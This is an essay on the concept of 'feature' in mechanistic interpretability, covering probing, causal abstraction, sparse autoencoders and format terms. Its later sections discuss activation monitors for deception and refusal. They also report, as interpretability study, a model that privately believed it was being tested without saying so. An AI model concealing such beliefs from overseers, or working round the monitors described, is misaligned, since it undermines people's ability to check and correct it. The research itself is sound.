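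An explanation can be faithful to a model in two ways. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. If a pupil has memorised a multiplication table, long multiplication gives the same answers as the pupil but is a poor explanation of how the pupil gets them. A feature can therefore predict a model's output perfectly without being part of how the model produced it.

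### Three criteria for representing a property

Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) takes three criteria for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science and matches each with an experiment. In her example, the transformer BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb.

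The activations must carry *information* about the property, in this case a word's part of speech. They pass this test if a probe can predict the property on examples outside its training data. Harding treats the whole pattern of activations across a task's inputs as the vehicle of representation, because a single activation is informative only to something that can decode the pattern.

A feature explains what a model does only if the model uses the information the feature carries to perform its task. To test this, a researcher removes the information, leaves everything else as it was, and checks whether the model does worse. After the removal, a probe that had given "noun" a probability of 95 per cent might give "noun" and "verb" equal probabilities. Every plausible probe has to become less certain, because if two neurons carry the same information and the researcher deletes it from only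 one, later layers can still read it from the other.

After a researcher removes a feature from a model's activations, probes for other properties must also give the same predictions as before. Suppose BERT has to choose between "wave" and "waves" after "the man with the children". A researcher who removes the information about which nouns are singular might accidentally scramble what the activations encode about the sentence's structure. BERT would then make mistakes whether or not it had been using the information about number.

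*Misrepresentation* must be possible, meaning that the activations can get the property wrong. To test for this, a researcher corrects the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, and checks whether the output improves. If BERT now gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the misrepresentation helps to explain the error. Ayonrinde and Jaburi restate this criterion in reverse, with the researcher inserting false information to cause a mistake. This shows that the model can be misled, but Harding's version is more useful for explaining mistakes the model makes on its own. In a later version of the paper, Harding observes that processing an input as though it had the wrong property usually, but not always, makes the output worse. Her test can therefore miss a misrepresentation that doesn't make the output worse.

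Nobody can check every plausible probe or every other property, so researchers train several probes and accept an approximation. Harding thinks representation is a matter of degree anyway, and she offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition.

A direction, a circle or an arbitrary code could satisfy all three criteria. But a researcher needs a hypothesis about the format before she can test whether the model uses the information, because which probes are plausible depends on how later layers read the activations. If those layers could only read linearly, for example, a nonlinear probe would be irrelevant.

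### Why decodable information may do nothing

A model can carry information that has no effect on its output. Information that an early layer adds to a transformer's residual stream can remain readable long after the last layer that uses it. A property may also be readable only because it correlates with another property that the model uses.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* collects evidence that this happens in practice. Ravichander and colleagues found in 2021 that models encode linguistic properties they do not need for their training task. In the same year, Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy in reading a property does not reliably indicate how much the property matters to the model's behaviour. Similarly, researchers can decode an object's category from activity in much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people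 categorise the object.

Joshi and colleagues use refusal to show which claims each kind of evidence supports. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer. The layer doesn't necessarily compute refusal, since an earlier layer might encode something that affects both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they influence refusal under the conditions tested, but other mechanisms might take over when someone tries a new way to trick the model. A third kind of claim is about a single case, such as that a certain change would have made the model refuse a request it answered. In their view, an SAE's latents and the automatic descriptions of them are evidence only of association, although people often draw much stronger conclusions from them.

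Interventions can also mislead. Briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, but when researchers destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers. The immediate effect therefore came at least partly from disturbing other circuits, not from losing the region's own function. In language models, interventions can instead understate a component's role. After researchers delete an attention head, later components partly compensate, so a head that is normally important may seem to matter little. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* concludes that a researcher should first state what operation a component performs, then predict which later quantities an intervention will change and which it won't.

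### Red eggs and blue cubes

Even when a model uses the information in a layer, there may be several ways to divide that information into features. A model that has to name red eggs, red cubes, blue eggs and blue cubes in pictures might, at one layer, represent colour along one axis and shape along a perpendicular axis. If u = (1, 0) stands for red, −u for blue, v = (0, 1) for egg and −v for cube, then a red egg produces the activation u + v, or (1, 1).

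An SAE with four latents could learn a dictionary of properties or a dictionary of objects.

| Object | Activation | With latents for properties | With latents for objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red egg | (1, 1) | red 1, egg 1 | red egg 1.41 |
| Red cube | (1, −1) | red 1, cube 1 | red cube 1.41 |
| Blue egg | (−1, 1) | blue 1, egg 1 | blue egg 1.41 |
| Blue cube | (−1, −1) | blue 1, cube 1 | blue cube 1.41 |

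Both dictionaries rebuild every activation exactly. As with the blue squares, the standard sparsity penalty is lower for the combinations, here the objects, because their total strength is √2 (about 1.41) instead of 2. A TopK SAE that keeps a single latent can rebuild the activations exactly only with the combinations, because "red" alone would rebuild a red egg as (1, 0).

None of this depends on what the model does next. Suppose one model's next layer takes the dot products with u and v, and so reads colour and shape separately. Another model's next layer has four neurons, one for each object. Each neuron takes the dot product with its own object's direction and becomes active only if the result is above 1. A red egg gives 1.41 for the red-egg neuron and 0 or less for the others. Both models name all four objects correctly, so we can't tell which one we have by testing it on those objects.

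Some interventions also can't distinguish the two models. If we replace the colour in the activation for a red egg with that of a blue cube, we get (−1, 1). This is the activation for a blue egg, so both models will classify it as a blue egg.

Deleting the colour is more informative, because it leaves (0, 1), which none of the four objects produces. The first model still detects "egg" at full strength and loses only the distinction between red and blue. In the second, the dot product is 0.71 for both egg neurons, below the threshold, so no neuron activates and the next layer receives neither shape nor colour. A green egg would also produce (0, 1), without any intervention, if it were neither red nor blue on the colour axis. Only the first model would then detect an egg. The dictionary of properties therefore explains the first model better, and the dictionary of objects explains the second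 better, even though the activations for the original pictures are identical.

### From memorised cases to computational primitives

Pictures usually differ in more than two ways. Suppose the layer also represents how furry an object is, along a third axis, and that a particular red egg has the activation (1, 1, 0.5). Separate latents for red, egg and furry have a total strength of 2.5. A latent for red eggs and another for furriness have a total of about 1.91. A single latent for this picture has a strength of √(1 + 1 + 0.25) = 1.5. As an SAE gets larger, the penalty may therefore push its latents from representing properties to representing objects, and eventually individual pictures.

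These dictionaries lie on a spectrum. At one end, each feature is a memorised case. In the middle, each feature is a group of cases that the model treats alike. At the other end, each feature is a computational primitive, a variable in the network's own algorithm.

Features anywhere on the spectrum can be useful. Programmers often test software by dividing the possible inputs into classes that the program should handle in the same way and trying a few from each. If a model treats all red eggs alike, a tester can try a few pictures from each of four classes of object instead of checking every picture. Some knowledge has no structure beyond the individual cases. For example, no rule predicts celebrities' birthdays, so a list may be the right explanation of how a model answers questions about them. But someone who divides the inputs differently from the network risks being wrong about how it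 treats new ones, as with the green egg.

The clearest examples of computational primitives come from small networks trained on simple algorithms, and even there they are hard to find. One well-studied network learned modular addition, which wraps around as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network represents each number by sines and cosines, so adding two numbers requires multiplying these values, which its neurons can't do directly.

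Researchers first ran the neurons on every possible input and found that multiplication described the results well, but this left open how the neurons did it. They later hypothesized that the neurons approximate two squares and subtract one from the other, since xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. For 3 and 5, this gives 16 − 1 = 15. Further work found that the neurons were instead approximating an integral of trigonometric functions that gives the right value. Saying that this part of the network multiplies describes its results well but is little help in working out the steps that produce them.

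### Testing a network against an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a network follows the steps of a simpler algorithm. It requires a map τ, which translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and a second map ω, which translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω translates,

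τ(the network's state after i) = the algorithm's state after ω(i).

In other words, we get the same result whether we change the network and then translate, or translate and then change the algorithm.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The input is a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. One algorithm compares the shapes, compares the faces, and then checks whether the two results agree. If a network works this way, it should have a vehicle for the result of comparing the faces. We can test this by copying that vehicle's state from one run into another.

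| Run | Shapes | Faces | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | same | different | no |
| Second input | different | same | no |
| First input, with the vehicle for faces taken from the second | same | same | yes |

Each input on its own produces "no", so if the swap produces "yes", the network can't have just copied the second input's answer. Researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and measure how often the network's output matches what the algorithm would produce. This share is called the network's interchange intervention accuracy.

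The vehicles can be easy to find in a network built by hand. Geiger and colleagues describe one in which two neurons calculate x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ for the codes of the two shapes and set negative results to zero. Both neurons are at zero if the shapes match, and only one is if they differ, so together they carry the result of the comparison. In a network trained on the task, researchers found no set of neurons that worked like this. But they found vehicles for both comparisons after rotating a layer's activations, as one would have to do to match two networks with different coordinates.

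A vehicle that passes this test nearly meets Harding's criteria. It carries information about whether the faces match, the network uses that information, and setting it to the wrong value produces a wrong answer.

### When almost any algorithm fits

A rotation is a simple map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be as complicated as we like. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that performs the task, at least when researchers use only values that occur in actual runs or in earlier swaps. The proof makes some further assumptions:

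- One could list all the possible inputs, as with texts.
- Every layer gives each input a different activation.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

The second assumption suggests why the result holds. If every input has its own activation, the activation identifies the input. A complicated enough map can then recover the input from the activation, compute the value each of the algorithm's variables should have, and match each value to some part of the activation. In that case, the map does the computation we meant to find in the network.

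Geiger and colleagues show how odd such a match can be. A circuit could compare the shapes, separately compute the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and output that answer without ever comparing the faces on their own. But the faces match exactly when the result for the shapes agrees with the final answer, so a map can recover whether the faces match from those two values. To imitate a change in the comparison of shapes, a researcher would have to rewire the step that computes the final answer so that it uses only the faces. If such interventions are allowed, the circuit counts as following the algorithm that compares each pair.

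Sutter and colleagues also trained linear maps and more complicated, nonlinear ones on a small network for comparing pairs. With rotations and similar linear maps, the network seemed to contain the two comparisons in its early layers but much less clearly in its third. With nonlinear maps, this difference between layers disappeared. The nonlinear maps even reached over 80 per cent accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

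They then tried a task in which a language model completes sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the person who isn't the giver. Nonlinear maps matched it perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, and also fitted small trained models that can't do the task. For a larger model, linear maps became more accurate during training at roughly the same time as the model got better at the task, whereas the most powerful map was nearly perfect from the start.

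Sutter and colleagues describe a "non-linear representation dilemma". If we allow only linear maps, we assume in advance how the network encodes information, but if we allow any map, we have no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. They say they can't formally justify concluding that the linear maps were the right ones, though they find that conclusion tempting because those maps tracked what the larger model had learned.

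One reply is that a map should work on inputs it was not trained on. Sutter and colleagues report that their nonlinear maps did badly when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. For one algorithm, which just copied the first shape, none of their maps did better than about 50 per cent.

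Geiger and colleagues develop this point further. They accept the theorem, and even that a network implements every algorithm that some map can fit to it. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation, because we almost always want an explanation to cover cases we haven't yet seen. If a child compares pairs of faces by the algorithm above, we expect her to manage pairs of arrows too, as long as she can tell up from down. Huang and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, found that locating an algorithm's variables in a language model with linear maps helped predict how well the model would do on variants of a task, such as when prices were in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. A vehicle can support such predictions only if new inputs affect it in the right way, which is unlikely if the map assembles it from unrelated parts of the network.

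This is a better reply than insisting on linear maps because it doesn't assume a format, but it replaces a simple test with an open-ended one. Researchers have to decide which new inputs matter, and when a map fails on them, the cause may be how the map was trained rather than the proposed algorithm. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on maps to vary with the kind of system and task.

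The theorem also means that a defender of "feature" cannot define a feature simply as whatever carries a variable in an algorithm that the network follows. With unrestricted maps, almost any collection of states would be a feature of some algorithm, so being a feature would predict nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's explanatory faithfulness has the same weakness, since it requires the steps of an explanation to match the network's activations, and a complicated enough map can make nearly anything match. Both ideas need a restriction on how vehicles may encode their contents, and that restriction is a claim about format.

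### Choosing between explanations

Researchers sometimes have to choose between two explanations that have both passed tests. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) mention two teams that analysed the same network on the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that can't both be right, although each seemed well supported. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the philosophy of science for standards that might settle such cases, and consider three the most important: simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

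How simple an explanation is depends on what we count. Suppose the eggs and cubes came in ten colours and ten shapes. A dictionary of properties would need 20 latents, with two active at a time, while a dictionary of objects would need 100, with one active at a time. The sparsity penalty still favours the dictionary of objects. But if we count the information needed to write down the whole explanation, the dictionary of properties is simpler. Picking one colour and one shape takes as much information as picking one object in a hundred, and the dictionary of properties has only a fifth as many directions to specify. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer this measure, called description length. They report that training SAEs to minimise it avoids some unwanted splitting of features and provides a principled way to choose the dictionary's size.

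An explanation is fruitful if it succeeds with data that nobody had when it was proposed, such as the green egg. It is hard to vary if no small change to it would fit the data better without making it more complicated. SAEs can do poorly on this second criterion because some latents improve the reconstruction but hardly affect the model's output, so a researcher could alter them without making worse predictions about what the model does. Enlarging the dictionary whenever something doesn't fit is a similar fault. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare it to adding epicycles, the extra circles astronomers once used to make their theories of the planets fit what they observed.

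The compact proofs method quantifies two of these standards. A researcher converts an explanation into a proof that the model's accuracy on a task is at least a certain value. The better the explanation, the shorter the proof and the closer that value is to the model's true accuracy. Checking every possible input gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof extremely long, so it sits at the memorising end of the spectrum. Understanding the mechanism lets the researcher skip most of the checking. Nobody yet knows how to get informative proofs for large models.

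Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main complaint about current work is that it explains each behaviour separately. Researchers usually study a circuit for one task without asking whether its parts also appear in others. Exceptions include induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text and that models seem to reuse for many tasks. They suggest that a catalogue of a model's features may be like a list of the beetles in a forest by someone who knows nothing about how beetles evolved or live together. This matters for the term "feature" because findings about one member of a natural kind are supposed to carry over to other members, and such a catalogue contains no findings of that sort.

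*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) focuses more on how researchers reach explanations than on ranking the finished ones. It recommends treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. For example, a researcher who finds a neuron that responds to French should check whether French can still be decoded without it, and one who finds a structure spread over many neurons should check whether a few of them would be enough.

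We can also know what each part does without knowing how the parts depend on each other. Before a mouse makes a learned movement, neurons in both halves of its brain show preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover in time. Either side can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which researchers could not have learned by studying one side alone.

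The paper's last recommendation is to look for what stays the same when a model's training, task or size changes, and then to reconsider the choice of unit. It cites studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant while the components implementing it changed. Researchers would have had to start again with each new model if they had explained the behaviour by naming particular attention heads or latents, but not if they had described the algorithm.

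## Should "feature" be replaced by terms for formats?

A circuit's algorithm can stay much the same from one model to the next while the attention heads and latents that carry it out change. Someone impressed by this might doubt that "feature" is a good scientific term, because it suggests that the same sort of thing turns up each time. Machery's argument against "concept" provides a pattern for the case against the word:

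1. Researchers use "feature" for neurons, directions, latents and manifolds.
2. These have few scientifically interesting properties in common, apart from carrying content.
3. What researchers learn about vehicles in one format often holds for other vehicles in that format, but fails for vehicles in a different one.
4. Features are therefore not a natural kind.
5. The general term encourages researchers to look for a nature that all features share, and there isn't one.
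6. Scientists should drop a term that names no natural kind, unless the benefits of keeping it clearly outweigh the costs.
7. The benefits of "feature" do not clearly outweigh its costs, so researchers should say "direction", "latent" or "manifold" instead.

This argument is a reconstruction. Nobody seems to have defended all of it, but several researchers hold parts of it. Joshi and colleagues distinguish most of the uses of "feature", and Barez and colleagues add manifolds by allowing a feature to have any shape. Mallory thinks that language models contain several formats side by side. Hindupur and colleagues found that a tool suited to one arrangement of concepts can miss concepts arranged differently. The rule for dropping terms comes from Machery. None of these works proposes giving up "feature". Barez and colleagues treat features as one of the field's foundations, although they list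 "the ontology question" among its open problems.

"Eliminativist" is a slightly misleading name for someone who accepts the argument, since she would agree that neurons, directions and manifolds exist. In *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't*, Ramsey argues that philosophers who only want to split a category should not call themselves eliminativists. Ramsey finds it ironic that these philosophers object to putting different things under one label but do this when they describe their own view.

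### Latents and neurons are not formats

"Latent" is a poor replacement because it doesn't name a format. It means only that a researcher found something with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Astronomers use "radio source" in much the same way, for pulsars, galaxies and anything else that a radio telescope picks up.

One dictionary can have latents for languages, each with its own axis, and latents for weekdays that lie on a ring. The SAE computes all their strengths with the same formula, so someone who knew only that they were latents couldn't predict what adding two of them would do. The word "latent" is still useful because some findings are about latents, such as how often they reappear when the random seed changes.

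Neurons are part of a network's design, and the design determines which values they can take. In many older networks, neurons set negative values to zero. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies language models whose neurons multiply two readings of the activation, so their output can be positive or negative. In Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani's terms, the two sorts of neuron have different inner constraints.

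"Direction" and "manifold" do describe geometry, but they cover too much. Every line through the space of activations is a direction, including countless lines the network never uses. A researcher would have to report her finding as "a direction that carries the content French and that later layers use", which is close to what Barez and colleagues mean by a feature. Weiskopf similarly objected to "prototype" because it also covers things that are not concepts.

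An eliminativist could repair this part of the argument by choosing narrower terms, such as "independent axes", "ring", "curve" and "arbitrary code". A researcher can use each of these to predict something about the effects of adding, averaging or deleting. This version of the argument is stronger, so it is the one worth testing.

### Which findings carry over?

Researchers have seldom measured the same property across several formats, so it is hard to judge whether features share few properties. Most discoveries about features concern neurons or latents. For example, universal neurons are inactive most of the time, and stable latents largely disappear when a network's weights are random. It is unclear whether rings and curves have similar properties.

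Some work in progress might help a defender of the general term. In a research note in Anthropic's May *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. Rings and curves also connect to later layers, so researchers could test the same prediction on every format. If it held for all of them, it would be a discovery about features in general.

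Whether a finding carries over also depends on the intervention. Engels and colleagues could change a model's answer by replacing the point for Monday on a ring with the point for another day. Researchers can do the same with independent axes by copying the values from a run on a different input. Both methods insert a state that the network produces on other inputs, so later layers should be able to use it whatever its shape. Adding, averaging and deleting, however, can produce states that never occur naturally, and their effects depend on the format.

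So the eliminativist is right about adding, averaging and deleting, but some claims about replacement hold across formats. This helps her opponent less than it might seem to, because replacing a state and checking the output is one of the main ways researchers establish that something is a feature. We should therefore expect features to pass that test.

Findings can also fail to generalize between representations with the same format. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B both arrange the weekdays in a ring, but researchers found evidence only for Mistral using the ring for arithmetic. A researcher who knows the format can calculate how an intervention will change the activation, but she still has to find out whether that change will affect the rest of the network.

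### How the case differs from Machery's

Machery's three kinds of concept differ in the information they contain and in the processes that use it, so nobody could work out a theory of dogs from a prototype of dogs. He did not divide concepts by format and resisted the suggestion that he should.

The eliminativist's case is easier to make for features than for concepts in one respect. Machery had to rely on disputed experiments to show that prototypes and theories behave differently, whereas the differences between a ring and a set of axes follow from their geometry. But the division between formats is also less deep. Features that carry the same content in different formats contain the same information, so a network can convert one format into another, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with its character counts when it breaks lines of text. If a network can do this within a single calculation, the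 two formats are more like decimal and binary notation for the same number than like two separate kinds of knowledge.

Formats might not be natural kinds either, because Boyd's account requires a kind's shared properties to be discovered empirically. We can work out from geometry alone that two points on a ring add up to something between them, just as we can work out that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees. So "ring" may be a useful term like "triangle" rather than the name of a natural kind like "copper".

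Rings in networks are a natural kind only if they share more than their geometry. There is a little evidence that they do, since three separately trained models arrange the months in a ring, which suggests a common cause in the text or the training. But models differ in whether they use their rings for arithmetic. The weekday ring in Llama 3.1 8B also has only seven meaningful positions, which may not be true of rings for continuous quantities.

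If formats are not natural kinds, Machery's rule counts against the replacement terms too. He would probably accept them anyway, just as he was willing to keep "representation" because it does little harm. The argument against "feature" then depends on showing that this word has misled researchers and that the words for formats have not.

### The strong feature hypothesis

The best evidence of harm is a view that was widespread in interpretability research around 2024, although few people stated it outright. The strong feature hypothesis combines two claims:

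- *The network computes with directions and nothing else.* The linear representation hypothesis has a weak form, on which networks encode some things as directions, and there is a lot of evidence for it. The strong form is that directions account for the whole computation and the rest is noise.
- *Each direction has one meaning.* It stands for a single thing that people can understand without knowing how the rest of the network uses it.

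If both claims were true, a long enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed a safety strategy along these lines, listing all of a model's features and checking that none is dangerous. After training an SAE with 34 million latents, researchers at Anthropic speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more features to find.

In 2024, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team who worked on SAEs argued that the strong hypothesis could be wrong. One worry was that a longer catalogue need not bring more understanding, since a large enough SAE could learn a separate latent for every text it saw. In a story by Jorge Luis Borges, a man with a perfect memory similarly gives each number its own name and cannot see why this isn't a number system.

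Another worry was about variables that exist only inside a calculation, such as a counter of how many times a program has repeated a step. If a network had such a counter, the counter might not correspond to anything in the text, and a researcher looking only at the inputs that activate it would struggle to label it. Labels can also hide what needs explaining. A unit that detects Arabic letters and a unit that is sensitive to Arabic grammar could both be labeled "Arabic", but a network would need very different mechanisms to compute them.

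The deepest objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who denied that a system must contain a representation of everything it knows. Suppose AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, chooses one move over another because it searched many moves ahead and found that the first led to better positions. The program need not represent this reason anywhere, because the reason depends on the whole search. Bacteria also behave in ways that help them reproduce without representing reproduction as a goal. If a language model pursued a goal in this way, even a complete catalogue of its features would not include that goal.

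These objections show that talk of features went along with a search for a complete list, as an eliminativist would expect. But changing the word would not have helped much. Dennett's point applies equally to a catalogue of axes, rings and curves. If everybody had said "direction" instead of "feature", the claim that networks compute only with directions might have been even harder to question. The DeepMind researcher preferred to use two words, "atom" for a direction and "feature" for the property it might stand for.

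Researchers have also moved away from the strong hypothesis while keeping the word "feature". The DeepMind researcher later judged that the hypothesis had become much less common and that SAEs were useful mainly for exploration. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* still describes SAEs as a valuable tool. Engels and colleagues found their rings by grouping SAE latents, so the search for features produced some of the best-known exceptions to the view that features are single directions.

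### Going back to neurons

The programme closest to the eliminativist's proposal comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata contrasts studying the network's own neurons and circuits with starting from "a list of hypothesized features" and training a second model to extract them. He thinks researchers adopted the second approach because they wrongly believed that superposition had tangled unrelated properties together.

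Part of his evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image network used in many of the field's early studies. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the design that left the network's size and training data unchanged. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" had one main job, and about 7 per cent had two related jobs. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

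He attributes many of the apparent mixtures to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. The neuron would seem to detect unrelated things if we examined it only at the end of training.

Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. Tigges and colleagues provide a measurement that depends less on such judgements. Removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations increased a model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent, according to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). Testingthewaters also points out that outsiders can't tell whether these techniques would work on companies' models with unpublished designs.

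If Goodfire's researchers are right, "neuron" could replace "feature" in many claims, but not all. Neurons exist only in certain blocks of a transformer, and researchers have found many directions and rings in the residual stream that runs between those blocks. Knowing that a neuron responds to only one thing also doesn't reveal the format of its input. If a neuron responds only to Monday, its input could represent Monday as a separate axis or as one point on a ring.

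### When should scientists drop a term?

Many scientific terms, such as "species", "gene" and "memory", have fragmented into several useful meanings, none of which is the correct one. Some philosophers of science suggest dropping such a term in some contexts and keeping it in others. On this view, the case for dropping it is stronger the more theoretical roles it has and the more an argument depends on its exact meaning. In materials science, for example, "hard" can mean difficult to scratch, dent or break. An engineer can use the word in conversation, but "difficult to scratch" is better in a report where the difference matters.

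A careful definition may not be enough to prevent disputes over a term. The philosopher Mathias Frisch argued that classical electrodynamics is an inconsistent theory, and he explained what he meant by "theory". His critics used the word slightly differently and still disagreed with him, although both sides took the theory to have nearly the same content.

This selective approach suits "feature" better than a general ban, whether or not features are a natural kind. Nobody is likely to be misled by a researcher who writes that she looked through some of an SAE's features. But if a company argues that its model is safe because engineers "removed the feature for deception", the whole argument depends on the word. Readers may think that the model can no longer represent deception, when the engineers have only deleted one direction in one layer.

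In *Against Natural Kind Eliminativism*, Conix and Chi (2020) defend the term "natural kind", which has fragmented at least as badly as "feature". Ian Hacking and David Ludwig had argued that philosophers should give it up. Its standard examples include tigers, gold, heat and multiple sclerosis, which seem to have nothing important in common, and no single theory covers them all.

Conix and Chi accept that the general concept has no theoretical role, but they think it is useful for investigation. A vague concept can help researchers start studying something they don't yet understand. Classical geneticists, for instance, had no overall theory of how genes control development, but they found mutations that interfered with a process and used them to study it. Biologists now use "gene" in at least three different ways, and comparing these has led to discoveries.

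Conix and Chi also argue that a term can hold a research community together. They counted citations of 96 papers on natural kinds in leading philosophy journals and found that the citing articles came from 103 subject fields, compared with only 49 for papers on laws of nature. They also looked at researchers who had cited the natural-kind papers in non-philosophical articles. About 83 per cent of these researchers' references to the philosophy journals were to papers on natural kinds. This figure is less impressive than it looks, because Conix and Chi selected the researchers for having cited such a paper. Anyone who had cited one and nothing else from the journals would count as 100 per cent.

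Conix and Chi decide whether a term should be dropped by asking whether the research it supports is making progress and whether a better alternative exists. Research on features is making progress, since researchers have learned which latents recur, which SAE designs miss which concepts, and how a network can change the format of a quantity. Several of these questions arise only if researchers group different formats together and ask how they are related.

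The eliminativist has a better answer about alternatives, because researchers who need a general word can say "representation" or "vehicle", and neither suggests a direction or an SAE latent as strongly as "feature" does. But this would replace one general term with another and keep the category. It would also break the link with the existing literature, which uses "feature" throughout. It is hard to tell how much the word itself unifies that literature, because machine learning researchers also use "feature" for any input variable. Conix and Chi left "objectivity" out of one of their comparisons for a similar reason.

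### What would researchers say instead?

The practical costs are easiest to see in claims about monitoring or changing a model. The examples below are invented.

| With "feature" | Without it |
|---|---|
| We monitor the model's feature for deception. | A linear probe on layer 20, trained on 2,000 labelled conversations, raises an alarm when its reading passes a threshold. |
| We deleted the feature for French. | We took the difference between the average French and English activations at layer 12, and set every activation's reading along that direction to its average. |
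| We changed the feature for Monday to Tuesday. | We rotated the activation by about 51 degrees in the plane that contains the ring of weekdays. |

The longer claims take more effort to write and read, but they contain information that a careful reader needs. The longer claim about deception does not imply that the model uses the direction, and it gives the reader reason to check whether the labelled conversations resemble those the monitor will be used on. The longer claim about French leaves open whether other layers or directions still carry the information. Only the claim about Monday names a format. The other two are better mostly because they describe the method and the location, which researchers could do while keeping the word "feature".

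Requiring format terms could also make some reports less accurate. Researchers often discover that a network represents something before they know how. A probe might identify Monday, for example, whether the days have separate axes or lie on a ring. A researcher who had to name the format would be guessing. The term "feature" lets her report the result and leave the format open, though this vagueness becomes a problem once she starts to predict what an intervention will do.

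### Reading activations as text

Some researchers are now trying to learn what a model represents without listing its features. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, but over the past year has turned to work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a similar, earlier change by Google DeepMind's team in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

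Lindsey worries that people will catch fewer problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, which makes monitors that inspect activations directly more urgent. Anthropic's researchers have also built tools that translate activations into words. Whether these tools show that researchers can manage without features, as an eliminativist might hope, depends on how the translation works.

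One tool, the Jacobian lens, still relies on directions. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each number in an activation changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts to get a readout of the concepts that a layer represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activations, fits a table to each group, and combines the results while mostly discarding the groups that give poor readouts. The result is still a single linear map for each layer, so the lens could pick out Monday on a ring but would miss anything that a weighted sum of the activation's numbers cannot reveal.

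Natural language autoencoders assume much less about format. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together, one to turn an activation into a written description and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The method uses no dictionary of latents, and a language model could in principle learn to describe a ring as easily as an axis. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

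This method avoids features in the sense of vehicles, but its descriptions are about features in the sense of contents, such as the belief that a conversation is a test. Like probes, it can also pick up information that the model never uses, because training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques.

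For some purposes, a reliable description would be enough. An auditor who wants to know whether a model represents that it may be in a test doesn't need to know which part of the activation carries that information. But an engineer who wants to remove this representation and leave everything else unchanged has to find the part that carries it, and the effect of deleting that part depends on the representation's format.

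## Can a mixed category of features still do explanatory work?

Suppose a language model keeps track of whether a text is French in two ways, with a single direction in an early layer and with a point on a ring of languages in a later one. An eliminativist would call these a direction and a ring, and would see no use for a word that covers both. There are at least three ways to defend calling them features, and each makes a prediction:

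- *Features are a functional kind.* The direction and the ring both carry the content French, and later layers use both. Whatever follows from this role should hold for both, despite the difference in format.
- *Features are hybrids.* The direction and the ring are connected parts of one larger unit, the model's feature for French. Changing one should therefore change the other.
- *Explanatory pluralism.* There is no single correct way to divide the model into features. Which division works best should depend on the researchers' aim, such as detecting French or removing it.

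### Features as a functional kind

Barez and colleagues call a feature a "manipulable manifestation of a concept of interest". They expect that strengthening or suppressing a feature will change the behaviour associated with the concept, whatever the feature's format.

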